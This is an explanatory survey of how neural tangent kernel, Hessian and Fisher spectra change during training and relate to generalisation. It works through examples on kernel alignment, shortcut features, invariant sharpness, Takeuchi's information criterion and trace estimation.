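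Fort and colleagues tested whether these changes were useful by training the full network up to a chosen moment, linearising it there, and continuing training with the kernel fixed. Kernels taken after three or four epochs outperformed the initial one by a factor of three. Kernels taken 15% to 45% of the way through training matched the performance of the fully trained network.

### How a kernel can align before it grows

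In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) showed that the NTK of a linear network with small initial weights can align with the target before the loss has fallen much, an effect they called silent alignment.

A two-layer linear network is enough to show the mechanism. Let the output be a·(Wx), for a vector a and a matrix W, and let the target be β·x, where β has length 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the NTK is xᵀ(WᵀW + ‖a‖²I)x′. Suppose that a starts with length 0.01 and that W initially maps every vector of length 1 to one of length 0.01. The kernel's initial eigenvalue is then 0.0002 in every direction.

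As long as the output is close to zero, gradient descent increases a at the rate Wβ and Wβ at the rate a. The two vectors therefore grow exponentially and become nearly parallel, while the effect of W on directions perpendicular to β barely changes. When both have reached a length of 0.1, the output is only 1% of the target and the loss has fallen by 2%. But the kernel's eigenvalue along β is already 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, about twice its value in every other direction. At the end of training both vectors have length 1, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 1. The kernel thus took on its final shape in the first 2% of learning and then grew a hundredfold. (With L layers instead of two, the final ratio is L.)

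Multiplying a kernel by a number that changes over time alters the speed of learning but not its path. The trained network in this example therefore makes almost the same predictions as regression with its final kernel, even though the kernel changed greatly during training. In networks with larger initial weights, the kernel changes while the network is learning, so this match is not guaranteed.

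### Why alignment could lower test error

For a fixed kernel, the exact formula gives a lower test error when more of the target lies along the top eigenvectors. Suppose a kernel has 100 equal eigenvalues and the target is a single mode with a coefficient of 1. With 50 noise-free examples and no ridge, the regression recovers half of the coefficient and the test error is 0.5. If training made that mode's eigenvalue 100 times larger, the regression would recover 99% of the coefficient and the test error would fall to 0.0002. For a target in any other mode, the test error would rise from 0.50 to 0.51.

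However, the formula assumes a fixed kernel. A kernel that has adapted to random labels can align perfectly with them and still be useless on new data. Baratin and colleagues also measured alignment on test images, which is better evidence of generalisation. But this requires the test labels, which can be used to measure the test error directly.

Baratin and colleagues suggest that alignment limits a network's capacity by concentrating learning in a few directions. They derived a complexity score from a bound on Rademacher complexity for models that are linear in their parameters and learn through a fixed sequence of kernels. The score is the sum, over all training steps, of the length of the weight update times the square root of the kernel's trace. It followed the shape of the generalisation gap when they varied network width or the share of corrupted labels. In a real network, however,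 the sequence of kernels depends on the labels, so the bound does not apply and the score is a heuristic.

### Alignment in different layers

Measuring alignment only in the last layer can be misleading. In *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Canatar and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, batch sizes and architectures, with and without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). They kept the 36 networks with more than 95% training accuracy, whose test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%. For each of ten layers, they computed the Gram matrix of the activations and its centred alignment with the labels. The penultimate layer's matrix is one term of the NTK, but none of these matrices is itself an NTK.

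Alignment increased from the first layer to the last. In the best network, the matrices of the last two layers started with 256 and 512 non-zero eigenvalues and ended with about ten large ones, one for each class. In the worst network, the penultimate layer aligned with the training labels, but the alignment of the layer before it barely improved.

| Alignment | Correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
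| Last layer, training images | 0.53 |
| Last layer, test images | 0.85 |
| Average of all layers, training images | 0.83 |
| Average of all layers, test images | 0.92 |

One network had an alignment of nearly 1 in its last two layers on the training images, but a test accuracy of only 75.2%. The training choices help to explain such cases. Last-layer alignment on the training images depended mostly on whether the optimiser used momentum (a correlation of 0.94) and little on data augmentation (0.16), while test accuracy depended more on augmentation (0.81).

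Canatar and Pehlevan also tracked the NTK of a small fully connected network as it trained on MNIST, summing the kernel over the classes. The summed kernel gradually approached the ideal kernel for the task, whose entry for two images is the inner product of their labels.

### One network trained in four ways

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) produced three kinds of final spectrum from the same initial weights by changing only the optimiser and the learning rate. The optimisers were gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch, and Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight. The network has one hidden layer of 1,500 tanh units. The 2,000 training inputs are Gaussian vectors of dimension 1,000, and the labels depend mainly on each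 input's component along one hidden direction β, with a small term for the input's length and some noise.

| Training | Learning rate | Final spectra | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5 | Unchanged | 0.364 |
| SGD | 0.1 | Unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | One outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Regression on the initial NTK | – | – | 0.319 |

The descriptions apply to the weight matrix, the conjugate kernel and the NTK. A heavy tail here means many eigenvalues have spread far above the original bulk. The two networks whose spectra changed did better than the initial kernel. The two whose spectra stayed the same did worse than the initial kernel, so an unchanged spectrum does not guarantee that a network performs as well as its initial kernel.

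Wang and colleagues proved that the bulk of the spectrum stays the same under gradient descent when only the first layer is trained, the activation function is smooth, and the width is a large enough multiple of the input dimension. The smallest eigenvalue of the initial NTK then stays well above zero, so the training loss falls exponentially and the weights do not have to move far. As a result, the sum of the squared changes in the kernel's entries stays below a constant R², however large the network and data set become, and so does the sum of the squared changes in its eigenvalues. If R = 10, the root-mean-square change is at most about 0.22 for 2,000 eigenvalues and about 0.007 for two million. A single eigenvalue could still move by as much as 10, so the theorem allows an outlier to appear, and with it the kind of feature learning that a fixed kernel cannot describe.

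Wang and colleagues trained the same network with SGD at many learning rates, each time until the training loss was below 0.00001. The largest eigenvalue separated from the bulk only when the learning rate was above a threshold. At those rates, the leading direction of the weight matrix also turned towards β, and the kernels' top eigenvectors turned towards the labels.

Earlier studies of large pretrained networks found that those with heavy-tailed weight spectra tended to generalise better. Wang and colleagues use two counterexamples to argue that heavy tails do not cause better generalisation. Drawing the initial weights from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, gives a heavy-tailed spectrum before training. They also trained a network with SGD that ended up with a heavy-tailed weight spectrum but had a test error of 1.48, which is worse than always predicting the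 average label.

In their account, generalisation depends on which directions make up the tail. They trained networks on a target with five hidden directions and compared these with the top 100 eigenvectors of WᵀW, where W is the matrix of first-layer weights. After training with Adam, the top eigenvectors aligned strongly with the five directions, much more than after gradient descent or SGD. The counterexamples show that a heavy tail is not sufficient for good generalisation. They do not establish whether the tail contributed to Adam's low error in the main experiment, because changing the optimiser also changed other properties of the trained weights.

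Wang and colleagues found a similar ordering in small convolutional networks trained on two CIFAR classes. Test accuracy was 79% where the NTK spectrum stayed the same, and 84% and 86.4% where its tail became heavier. But when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify the sentiment of tweets, the largest eigenvalue of its conjugate kernel first shrank and then grew. The corresponding eigenvector became more aligned with the labels even while the eigenvalue was shrinking.

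### Fisher eigenvalues with true and shuffled labels

Bauer and colleagues measured the Fisher spectrum of a ResNet20 at several stages of training on CIFAR-10, until it classified every training image correctly. The trained network had ten large eigenvalues, as many as there are classes. Training moved eigenvalues from the middle of the range into the lower tail. By the end, each tenfold range in the tail held roughly the same number of eigenvalues. This pattern resembles the "sloppy" spectra that Yang and colleagues used in their PAC-Bayes bounds.

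They then trained the network on the same images with shuffled labels, which it also learned perfectly. This time the number of medium and large eigenvalues grew during training and the number of very small ones fell. The inputs, the architecture and the final training accuracy were the same in both cases, so the difference between the spectra must come from the labels.

The true-label result need not contradict the hundredfold growth that Baratin and colleagues observed, because the two groups measured different matrices. As a softmax classifier becomes more confident, its Fisher eigenvalues can shrink while those of the unweighted NTK grow. Confidence may also explain part of the difference between true and shuffled labels. A network that has memorised shuffled labels is probably less certain about unseen images, which would raise its Fisher eigenvalues on them. Bauer and colleagues studied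 how much parameters can vary without harming performance, and did not relate the spectra to test error.

### Known features in modular addition

In most networks nobody knows which features the kernel should align with, so Lin chose a task where those features are known, adding two numbers modulo 29. Lin trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. The network showed "grokking", a sudden onset of generalisation long after it had fitted its training data. Its test accuracy jumped from 0% to 100% between epochs 75 and 100.

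After this jump, the network uses sines and cosines of a and b in its first layer and combines them into sines and cosines of a + b and a − b. Each of these four quantities has a family of 28 functions. The trained NTK's spectrum has two groups of 56 eigenvalues, the size of two families, and each group is followed by a sharp drop. Lin measured the overlap between each group's eigenvectors and one family, on a scale where 28 is a perfect match and random vectors score about 1.8. The first group scored 27.5 for functions of a, and the second scored 26.5 for functions of a + b.

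The second group's overlap with functions of a + b was small at initialisation and rose smoothly during training, fastest around the onset of grokking. The first group already matched functions of a and b before training began. The network receives each number as a string of zeros with a single 1, so the first layer's contribution to the kernel is zero unless two pairs share a number in the same position. This symmetry produces sines and cosines even with random weights, so a match between top eigenvectors and useful features is not always a result of learning.

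Lin found the same timing in a small transformer trained on modular addition. The top five eigenvectors of its output-layer kernel matched the relevant functions of a + b almost perfectly, and this overlap grew fastest near the onset of generalisation.

Lin compared the top eigenvectors for Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model, with 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as whether it is a noun. The best eigenvector identified 13 of the 14 properties more accurately than the best principal component of the model's activations. Lin describes all these results as correlational.

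### Top eigenvectors that encode shortcuts

A kernel can also align with cues that predict the label only in the training data. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in a set of training photographs appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The background then predicts the label almost as well as the bird does, but fails on photographs where background and bird are unrelated. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that such shortcuts tend to have large eigenvalues because they are common in the training data.

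They prove this for linear networks on data that form clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue in the direction of a centre μ is

π‖μ‖² + s,

where π is the cluster's share of the data and s is the average variance within clusters. Under squared loss, the trained network gives this direction a weight of size π‖μ‖/(π‖μ‖² + s).

Suppose that each of two classes has a common cluster with 45% of the data and a rare one with 5%, all centres have length 1, and s = 0.1 in every cluster. The eigenvalues are then 0.55 for the common clusters and 0.15 for the rare ones, and the weights are 0.82 and 0.33. The network misclassifies about 2% of the common examples and 20% of the rare ones. With the same kernel, eigenvalues and trained weights, its error rate is 3.7% on data like the training set but 11% on data where common and rare examples are equally frequent.

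With s = 0.001, the weights would be 0.998 and 0.98, and the imbalance would nearly vanish. A large eigenvalue makes a shortcut faster to learn, but the shortcut's excess influence after training also depends on the spread within the clusters and the length of their centres. A longer centre raises the eigenvalue but can lower the weight. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how much can be inferred from the spectrum about a shortcut's influence on the trained network.

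Lim and colleagues tested the idea on a pretrained ResNet-18 with photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces. For each data set, they inspected the network's mistakes and identified the shortcut it seemed to use instead of the correct rule. Labels based on this shortcut had a higher kernel alignment than the true labels. The shortcut labels also matched the test predictions better, but the researchers had chosen them for that reason. In a more controlled experiment, they added a small patch to one corner of most MNIST images from one class. The alignment of labels based on the patch increased with the patch's size.

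Baratin and colleagues had warned that learning a few highly predictive features could make networks brittle when a correlation in the training data is spurious. Measuring alignment on held-out images would not reveal this brittleness if those images contained the same correlation.

### Timing and cause

A kernel that aligns with the labels just before or during an improvement in test accuracy need not have caused it. The kernel determines how the next small training step changes the predictions, but that step also changes the kernel, since the kernel and the predictions depend on the same weights. In Lin's network for modular addition, one part of the NTK is the Gram matrix of the hidden activations, so once the hidden units compute sines and cosines of a + b, the kernel's eigenvectors reflect them. The change in the weights is enough to explain both the alignment and the jump in test accuracy.

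Many other quantities change over the same few epochs. Fort and colleagues copied partly trained networks and finished training the copies on different random batches. Copies made after the first two or three epochs ended up in the same region of low loss, but earlier copies did not. The kernel's rapid phase ends at about the same time, so an early change in the spectrum could be a by-product of whatever determines the region where the network ends up. Their frozen-kernel experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that the kernel from a given moment is sufficient to finish the task. It does not show whether the eigenvalues or the eigenvectors made the kernel sufficient, which would require deliberately changing one of them.

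Alignment can also appear without any benefit. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated how a single gradient step changes the Gram matrix of each layer's activations in a very wide linear network. The step adds a component that points towards the target and is 14 times as strong in the third layer as in the first. Kernel ridge regression on the new matrix gives the old predictions multiplied by a constant of at least 1, and without a ridge the predictions do not change. The step can reduce test error if the inputs vary strongly along a direction related to the target. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the aligned component still appears, but Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that the new matrix never gives lower test error than the initial one with the best ridge.

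## Comparisons across many trained networks

Because the weights, the kernel and the test accuracy all change together in a single training run, many researchers instead compare hundreds or thousands of networks trained with different settings. They compute one number from each network's spectrum, such as the trace or the largest eigenvalue, and check whether it ranks the networks by how well they generalise. A number that did this reliably would help in choosing between networks even if nobody could explain why.

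### How a training setting can create a correlation

The usual score for such a ranking is Kendall's rank correlation coefficient. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller one. The coefficient is the average over all pairs. A coefficient of 0.4 means the measure orders 70% of the pairs correctly.

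A positive coefficient can be misleading, as in this invented example:

| Learning rate | Width | Sharpness | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 1 | 6% |
| High | 200 | 2 | 5% |
| High | 400 | 3 | 4% |
| Low | 100 | 11 | 16% |
| Low | 200 | 12 | 15% |
| Low | 400 | 13 | 14% |

Of the 15 pairs, sharpness correctly ranks the nine with different learning rates and incorrectly ranks the six with the same learning rate, so the coefficient is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2. It is positive only because a low learning rate raises both sharpness and the generalisation gap.

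*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) introduced a "granulated" coefficient to expose such cases. It compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate), gives each hyperparameter its own score, and averages the scores. In the example, the scores are 1 for the learning rate and −1 for the width, so they average 0. In the paper's experiments, a measure that tracked only network depth and was otherwise random would have an ordinary coefficient of 0.362 but a granulated one of 0.11.

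Even the granulated coefficient does not establish a cause. The score of 1 for the learning rate would appear if lower sharpness reduced the gap, but also if a high learning rate reduced sharpness and the gap independently. Jiang and colleagues call their coefficient only a small step towards separating these explanations.

### Sharpness in the first large comparisons

Most of the spectral quantities in these comparisons are measures of sharpness. Near a minimum, adding independent random noise of variance ρ² to every weight raises the training loss on average by ρ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. The worst possible weight change of length ρ raises it by ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. When the network fits its data exactly under squared loss, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue equal those of the Fisher matrix, up to a constant factor.

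Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven hyperparameters. They stopped training each network at the same training loss and tested how well more than 40 measures predicted generalisation. Measures based on sharpness did best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and the product of the layers' spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap.

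Even the measures rated best overall made many errors. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) quotes granulated coefficients of 0.360 and 0.398 for two of the measures, which combine sharpness with the size of the weights. These two measures ordered roughly 70% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison also included the Fisher–Rao norm of Liang and colleagues, which later reviewers described as a poor guide to generalisation.

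An average can also hide complete failures. A measure that is always right in nine comparisons and always wrong in a tenth scores 0.8 on average, but it would mislead anyone whose problem resembled the tenth. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Džiugaitė and colleagues therefore examined 24 of the measures separately in each "environment", such as a change from one particular learning rate to another. Across 1.6 million evaluations, every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one environment. Some were fairly reliable in 90% of environments on the house-number data set, but none was reliable on both data sets.

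### One function with many spectra

Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2017, that two sets of weights can compute the same function but have very different sharpness. A single ReLU unit with two weights, a and w, can show this. Its output is a × max(0, wx), and the only training input is x = 1. If a = w = 1, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (1, 1), so the Fisher matrix under squared loss has two rows of (1, 1) and eigenvalues 2 and 0.

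Multiplying w by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the test error is unchanged too. But the derivative with respect to w is now 0.1 and the derivative with respect to a is 10, so the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0. The non-zero eigenvalue is a² + w², which rescaling can make arbitrarily large, although for this unit it can't go below 2. The NTK shares this eigenvalue, so the objection also applies to it.

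The eigenvalues alone therefore cannot determine test error, but they could still correlate with it among networks trained in the usual way. Under gradient descent with very small steps, w² − a² stays constant for this unit, so a network that starts with balanced weights does not move towards the extreme rescalings in the objection.

One reply to the objection is to measure changes relative to the size of each weight. This "adaptive sharpness" multiplies each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two corresponding weights. In the example, both versions of the unit then give the same matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and therefore the same sharpness.

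### The Fisher matrix as a measure of distance

Another reply uses the Fisher matrix F to measure how far a change in the weights moves the predictions. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, define sharpness as the trace of F⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian. Expressing a weight in units ten times smaller makes its value ten times larger and its diagonal entries in F and H 100 times smaller, so the factors cancel. They prove that, at a minimum, the trace also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters. Jang and colleagues had already proposed an invariant sharpness measure based on the Fisher matrix in 2022.

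The proof requires F to be invertible, but F is not invertible for the ReLU unit. Rescaling leaves the output unchanged, so the direction of rescaling is an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue zero. The same is true of every ReLU network that permits such rescaling, so the proof does not cover the networks in the original objection unless it is extended to handle zero eigenvalues.

Dividing by F also removes most of the information about curvature. For squared loss, and for the cross-entropy loss of a softmax classifier, the Hessian is F plus the residual curvature. The trace of F⁻¹H is therefore the number of parameters plus a term from the residual curvature. If a network fits its data exactly under squared loss, that term is zero and the sharpness equals the number of parameters, however well the network generalises.

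Ahmed and colleagues tested an approximation that keeps only the diagonals of the two matrices and adds a small constant to each Fisher entry before dividing. They trained networks with three batch sizes, the number of examples used at each step:

| Images | Batch size | Fisher-based sharpness | Trace of the Hessian | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 98.1% |
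| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 299.0 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 825.7 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 1,658.8 | 76.6% |

In every row, the Fisher-based sharpness is between 429 and 500 times the ordinary trace. The two measures therefore rank these networks identically, although Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the Fisher-based measure follows generalisation in ways the ordinary trace does not. One would expect a nearly constant ratio if the added constant were much larger than most of the Fisher entries. Such a constant also breaks the invariance, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is only approximately invariant.

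The two measures give opposite rankings for two CIFAR-10 networks trained at the same batch size, one with Adam and one with SGD. The Adam network had lower Fisher-based sharpness but a higher Hessian trace. Its accuracy was slightly lower (79.4% against 80.3%), so the Hessian trace ranked the two correctly. When Ahmed and colleagues varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, the Fisher-based measure put four of six pairs in the wrong order, which they attribute to unstable training at high learning rates.

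Their paper supports the invariance of the measure where F has an inverse, but it does not show that the measure predicts generalisation. The bound they derive has the sharpness in a denominator, so as printed it allows a larger generalisation gap for flatter minima, the opposite of their conclusion. They also argue that SGD favours minima with low Fisher-based sharpness, but the preference they derive depends only on the determinant of H. As they acknowledge, F enters because they multiply and divide by its determinant.

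### Invariant sharpness in modern networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether earlier measures had fallen short because they lacked invariance. They used adaptive sharpness and compared only networks with the same architecture, measured on the same training images. Earlier comparisons had mostly used small convolutional networks, but they concentrated on transformers.

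The rank correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The study also covered pretrained image and language models fine-tuned on new tasks. Overall, sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. These settings improved generalisation in some setups and harmed it in others, so the sign of the correlation between sharpness and generalisation also changed. In several cases, sharper networks did consistently better on data that differed from the training data.

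Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which the quantity responsible for generalisation was known. Different definitions of sharpness gave completely different trends, and the right definition depended strongly on the data. Making sharpness invariant to arbitrary rescaling therefore does not establish which directions in parameter space matter for a given task.

More recent proposals use more of the spectrum. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures how unevenly the Hessian's eigenvalues are spread, using a family of entropies with an adjustable parameter α. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it had a stronger rank correlation with the generalisation gap than the other sharpness measures tested. But the reported values are for whichever α gave the highest correlation, which favours the new measure. With 20 networks, the highest Kendall coefficient among ten independent measures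 unrelated to the gap would average about 0.25. The advantage is probably smaller here because different values of α give related measures. Choosing α on one set of networks and testing it on another would remove this advantage.

*Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2025) argues that small changes in training can substantially alter many generalisation measures while barely affecting the network's performance. When networks are trained in slightly different ways, such a measure can therefore rank them by training procedure rather than by how well they generalise.

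### Adding the noise in the gradients

Sharpness describes how much the loss rises when the weights move. Takeuchi's information criterion, which Kei Takeuchi published in 1976, also includes how far a limited training sample moves them. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on new data and H the Hessian of that loss. Let C be the label-based matrix from the first section, which is the average over examples of the loss gradient multiplied by its transpose.

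At θ*, the loss gradient averages to zero over the whole population. Its average over N training examples is a random vector g with covariance C/N. Training moves the parameters to the minimum of the training loss, which is a step of about −H⁻¹g. The step lowers the training loss by ½gᵀH⁻¹g and raises the expected test loss by the same amount. The two losses have the same expected value at θ*, so on average the difference between them after training is

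generalisation gap ≈ trace of (H⁻¹C) / N.

Suppose a model estimates the mean of some numbers with the loss ½(θ − x)². The curvature is 1 whatever the data, and C is the variance of the numbers. With N = 100, the gap is 0.01 if the variance is 1 and 0.04 if it is 4, although the sharpness is the same in both cases.

With many parameters, the trace is the sum of cᵢ/λᵢ, where λᵢ is an eigenvalue of H and cᵢ is the variance of the gradients along its eigenvector. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. If the gradient variances are also 1 and 0.01, the sum is 2, but if both variances are 1, it is 101. A flat direction therefore inflates the sum unless the gradients vary little along it. When the model's probabilities are exactly right, C equals H and every direction contributes 1, so the gap is P/N, as in Akaike's better-known information criterion.

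### Testing the criterion

The derivation assumes a single minimum, an invertible Hessian and a large sample. The Hessians of deep networks have many eigenvalues close to zero, and dividing by them makes the trace unstable. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) dropped all eigenvalues below a thousandth of the largest. Lower cut-offs sometimes gave very noisy estimates, and higher ones gave values that were far too small.

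They trained five small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, with various learning rates, batch sizes and training-set sizes. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly. In their scatter plots, the criterion followed the generalisation gap closely across all these networks, while the trace of the Hessian was much more weakly related to it. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix made almost no difference. An approximation that needs even less computation, the trace of C divided by the trace of F, worked well for large gaps but tended to overestimate small ones.

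However, Thomas and colleagues computed these matrices on test data, and C depends on the test labels. For squared loss, the ratio of the two traces is exactly a weighted average of the squared test errors, with more weight on examples that have large gradients, so a strong correlation with the gap is not surprising. If the matrices were computed on the training data, the estimated gap would be zero for every network that fits its labels exactly. The experiment supports the formula as an explanation of the gap, but anyone who has the test labels can measure the gap directly.

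Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the test to more than 5,000 networks, again using held-out data to estimate the criterion. They argue that the criterion should work for networks close to the lazy regime, and use the number of parameters per training example as a rough indicator of closeness. The table gives rank correlations (Spearman's, which also run from −1 to 1) between the gap and the ratio of traces for some of their 15 settings. TinyMNIST is a set of shrunken digit images.

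| Network | Images | Parameters per example | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | TinyMNIST | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| Three layers | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Three linear layers with skip connections | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Six layers | MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

The criterion did well in all the larger settings, whereas the traces of the individual matrices did not correlate with the gap. In one hyperparameter selection test, using the criterion to stop unpromising runs early kept the best candidate, while using the held-out loss kept only the third best.

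Closeness to the lazy regime is a doubtful explanation for these results. Naganuma and colleagues did not measure how much the kernels changed during training, and they note that having many parameters per example is not enough to keep a kernel fixed. In their theoretical argument, they infer that the Fisher matrix is invertible from the NTK having only positive eigenvalues. But the two matrices share only their non-zero eigenvalues. When there are more parameters than training outputs, the Fisher matrix of the training set also has zero eigenvalues, so it is not invertible.

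The correlation also depends on how the criterion is approximated. For the two-layer network on TinyMNIST, the criterion computed with the full Fisher matrix had a correlation of 0.53 with the gap. Keeping only the diagonals changed this to −0.31, and the ratio of traces gave −0.46. Nobody can run the same check on the larger networks, because the full matrix for a ResNet-8 would need about 200 terabytes of memory. The strong correlations in the lower half of the table are therefore for the weighted-error ratio, and may be little evidence about the criterion itself.

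Relying on held-out labels may be hard to avoid. Naganuma and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Gastpar and colleagues that, for overparameterised networks, no bound computed from the training data alone can be tight for every learning algorithm and data distribution.

Results for information criteria are less encouraging in a broader benchmark, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), which compares more than 40 measures on ordinary test data and on shifted data, which differ from the training set. According to Naganuma and colleagues' summary, information criteria often had almost no predictive power on ordinary data but could become highly predictive on shifted data. For other measures, the rank correlation changed sign. In ResNets, it fell from 0.39 on ordinary data to −0.36 on shifted data for a measure based on the entropy of the predictions, and from 0.02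 to −0.30 for the gradient noise scale.

### Ranking architectures before training

Some researchers use the NTK to choose an architecture without training any of the candidates. In *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021), Chen, Gong and Wang scored untrained networks by the condition number of the NTK, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. They combined this with a count of the regions in which each network is linear. A low condition number suggests that a network will be easy to train.

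The condition number does not depend on the labels. For the small NTK from the first section, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), it is 6.9 whether the labels are (1, 1) or (1, −1), although the estimated test errors differ by a factor of 13. An architecture search compares networks on the same task, so the condition number could still rank them correctly if they differed mainly in how easily they train. But Xiao and colleagues' well-conditioned chaotic networks did not generalise, so a search cannot rely on the condition number alone.

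In *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective* (2022), Mok and colleagues found that NTK scores from the initial kernel did not reliably predict trained accuracy across different families of architectures. They pointed to changes in the kernel during training as an explanation, and proposed instead to train each candidate network briefly and measure how well its gradients align with the labels. Their use of labels fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the spectrum predicts a kernel's error less reliably without them.

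### Estimating the Fisher matrix in large networks

All comparisons of large networks depend on estimates of the Fisher matrix, because computing it exactly takes too much computation. Even its diagonal requires one backward pass (a gradient calculation) for every class on every example, or 819,200 passes for 8,192 images and 100 classes. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, studied less computationally intensive methods for classifiers.

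Bounds on the trace give its rough scale. One upper bound sums the squared gradient lengths of the outputs before the softmax, each weighted by the probability of its class. Suppose an example has two classes with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the two outputs have gradients of length 1 at right angles. The bound is then 1, but the example's true contribution to the trace is 1 − 0.99² − 0.01² ≈ 0.02, so the bound is about 50 times too large. This factor grows as the network becomes more confident, so ranking networks by the bound could reverse their true order.

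Sun's main proposal is a random estimate that takes one backward pass per batch. For each example and class, the method multiplies the log-probability by the square root of the probability and by a random sign, then adds up these terms and takes the gradient of the sum. The squared entries of this gradient estimate the Fisher diagonal, and their sum estimates the trace. With two terms whose gradients are g₁ and g₂, the square is g₁² + g₂² ± 2g₁g₂. The term ±2g₁g₂ is positive as often as it is negative, so on average it cancels and leaves the correct sum, g₁² + g₂².

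The standard deviation of each diagonal estimate is at most √2 times the true value. Averaging over 128 similar batches lowers this bound to about 12.5% of the true value. Sun compared the method with the label-based matrix, which also takes one backward pass per batch. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the true diagonal entry.

| Model | Task | Label-based matrix | Random-sign estimate |
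|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Sentiment of film reviews | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| RoBERTa | Whether one sentence implies another | 53.9 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Wav2Vec2 | Spoken commands | 56.8 | 0.17 |

Very small entries can dominate an average of relative errors, so the label-based trace may be more accurate than it appears from these numbers. Its errors are still a problem for comparisons between networks because they depend on how well each network fits its labels. Under squared loss, two networks with the same Fisher matrix but residuals of 0.1 and 0.01 on every example would have label-based traces that differ by a factor of 100. A correlation between this trace and generalisation could therefore come entirely from differences in training error.

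Random errors in trace estimates weaken a real correlation between trace and generalisation. If the true traces of two networks differ by 10% and each estimate has an independent error of 12.5%, the estimates put the networks in the right order only about 71% of the time. The size of the error also depends on the spectrum. With Gaussian random numbers in place of signs, an estimate from one random draw has a relative variance of 2Σλᵢ²/(Σλᵢ)². The relative standard deviation is 14% for 100 equal eigenvalues but 141% if one eigenvalue makes up nearly the whole trace. Networks with a few dominant outliers therefore need many more random draws than networks with even spectra to compare their traces reliably.

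## Experiments that change the spectrum

Training settings can affect the spectrum and the test error separately, so comparing networks trained with different settings does not establish that the spectrum affects the error. An intervention changes the spectrum deliberately, and if nothing else relevant changes with it, any difference in test error must come from the spectrum.

A clean experiment would change the eigenvalues while keeping the eigenvectors, the training data and the training error the same, and then measure the error on new data. This is hard to do in a trained network, where the eigenvalues, eigenvectors and predictions all depend on the same weights, so changing one usually changes the others. With a fixed kernel, researchers can choose the eigenvalues directly.

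### Choosing a kernel's eigenvalues

In *Controlling the Inductive Bias of Wide Neural Networks*, Geifman, Barzilai and colleagues (2023) compute a kernel matrix for the training and test inputs together, then keep its eigenvectors and replace each eigenvalue λ with g(λ) for a chosen function g. They prove that, as the number of inputs grows, the new matrix approaches that of a kernel with the same eigenfunctions as the original and eigenvalues g(λ).

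They then started from a Laplace kernel and compared several choices of g. The inputs were spread uniformly over a sphere, and the regression used no ridge. The labels were pure noise, so the best possible prediction was zero everywhere. Kernels whose eigenvalues fell more slowly had lower test error. Only the eigenvalues differed, so this is clean evidence that they affect how much noisy labels raise test error.

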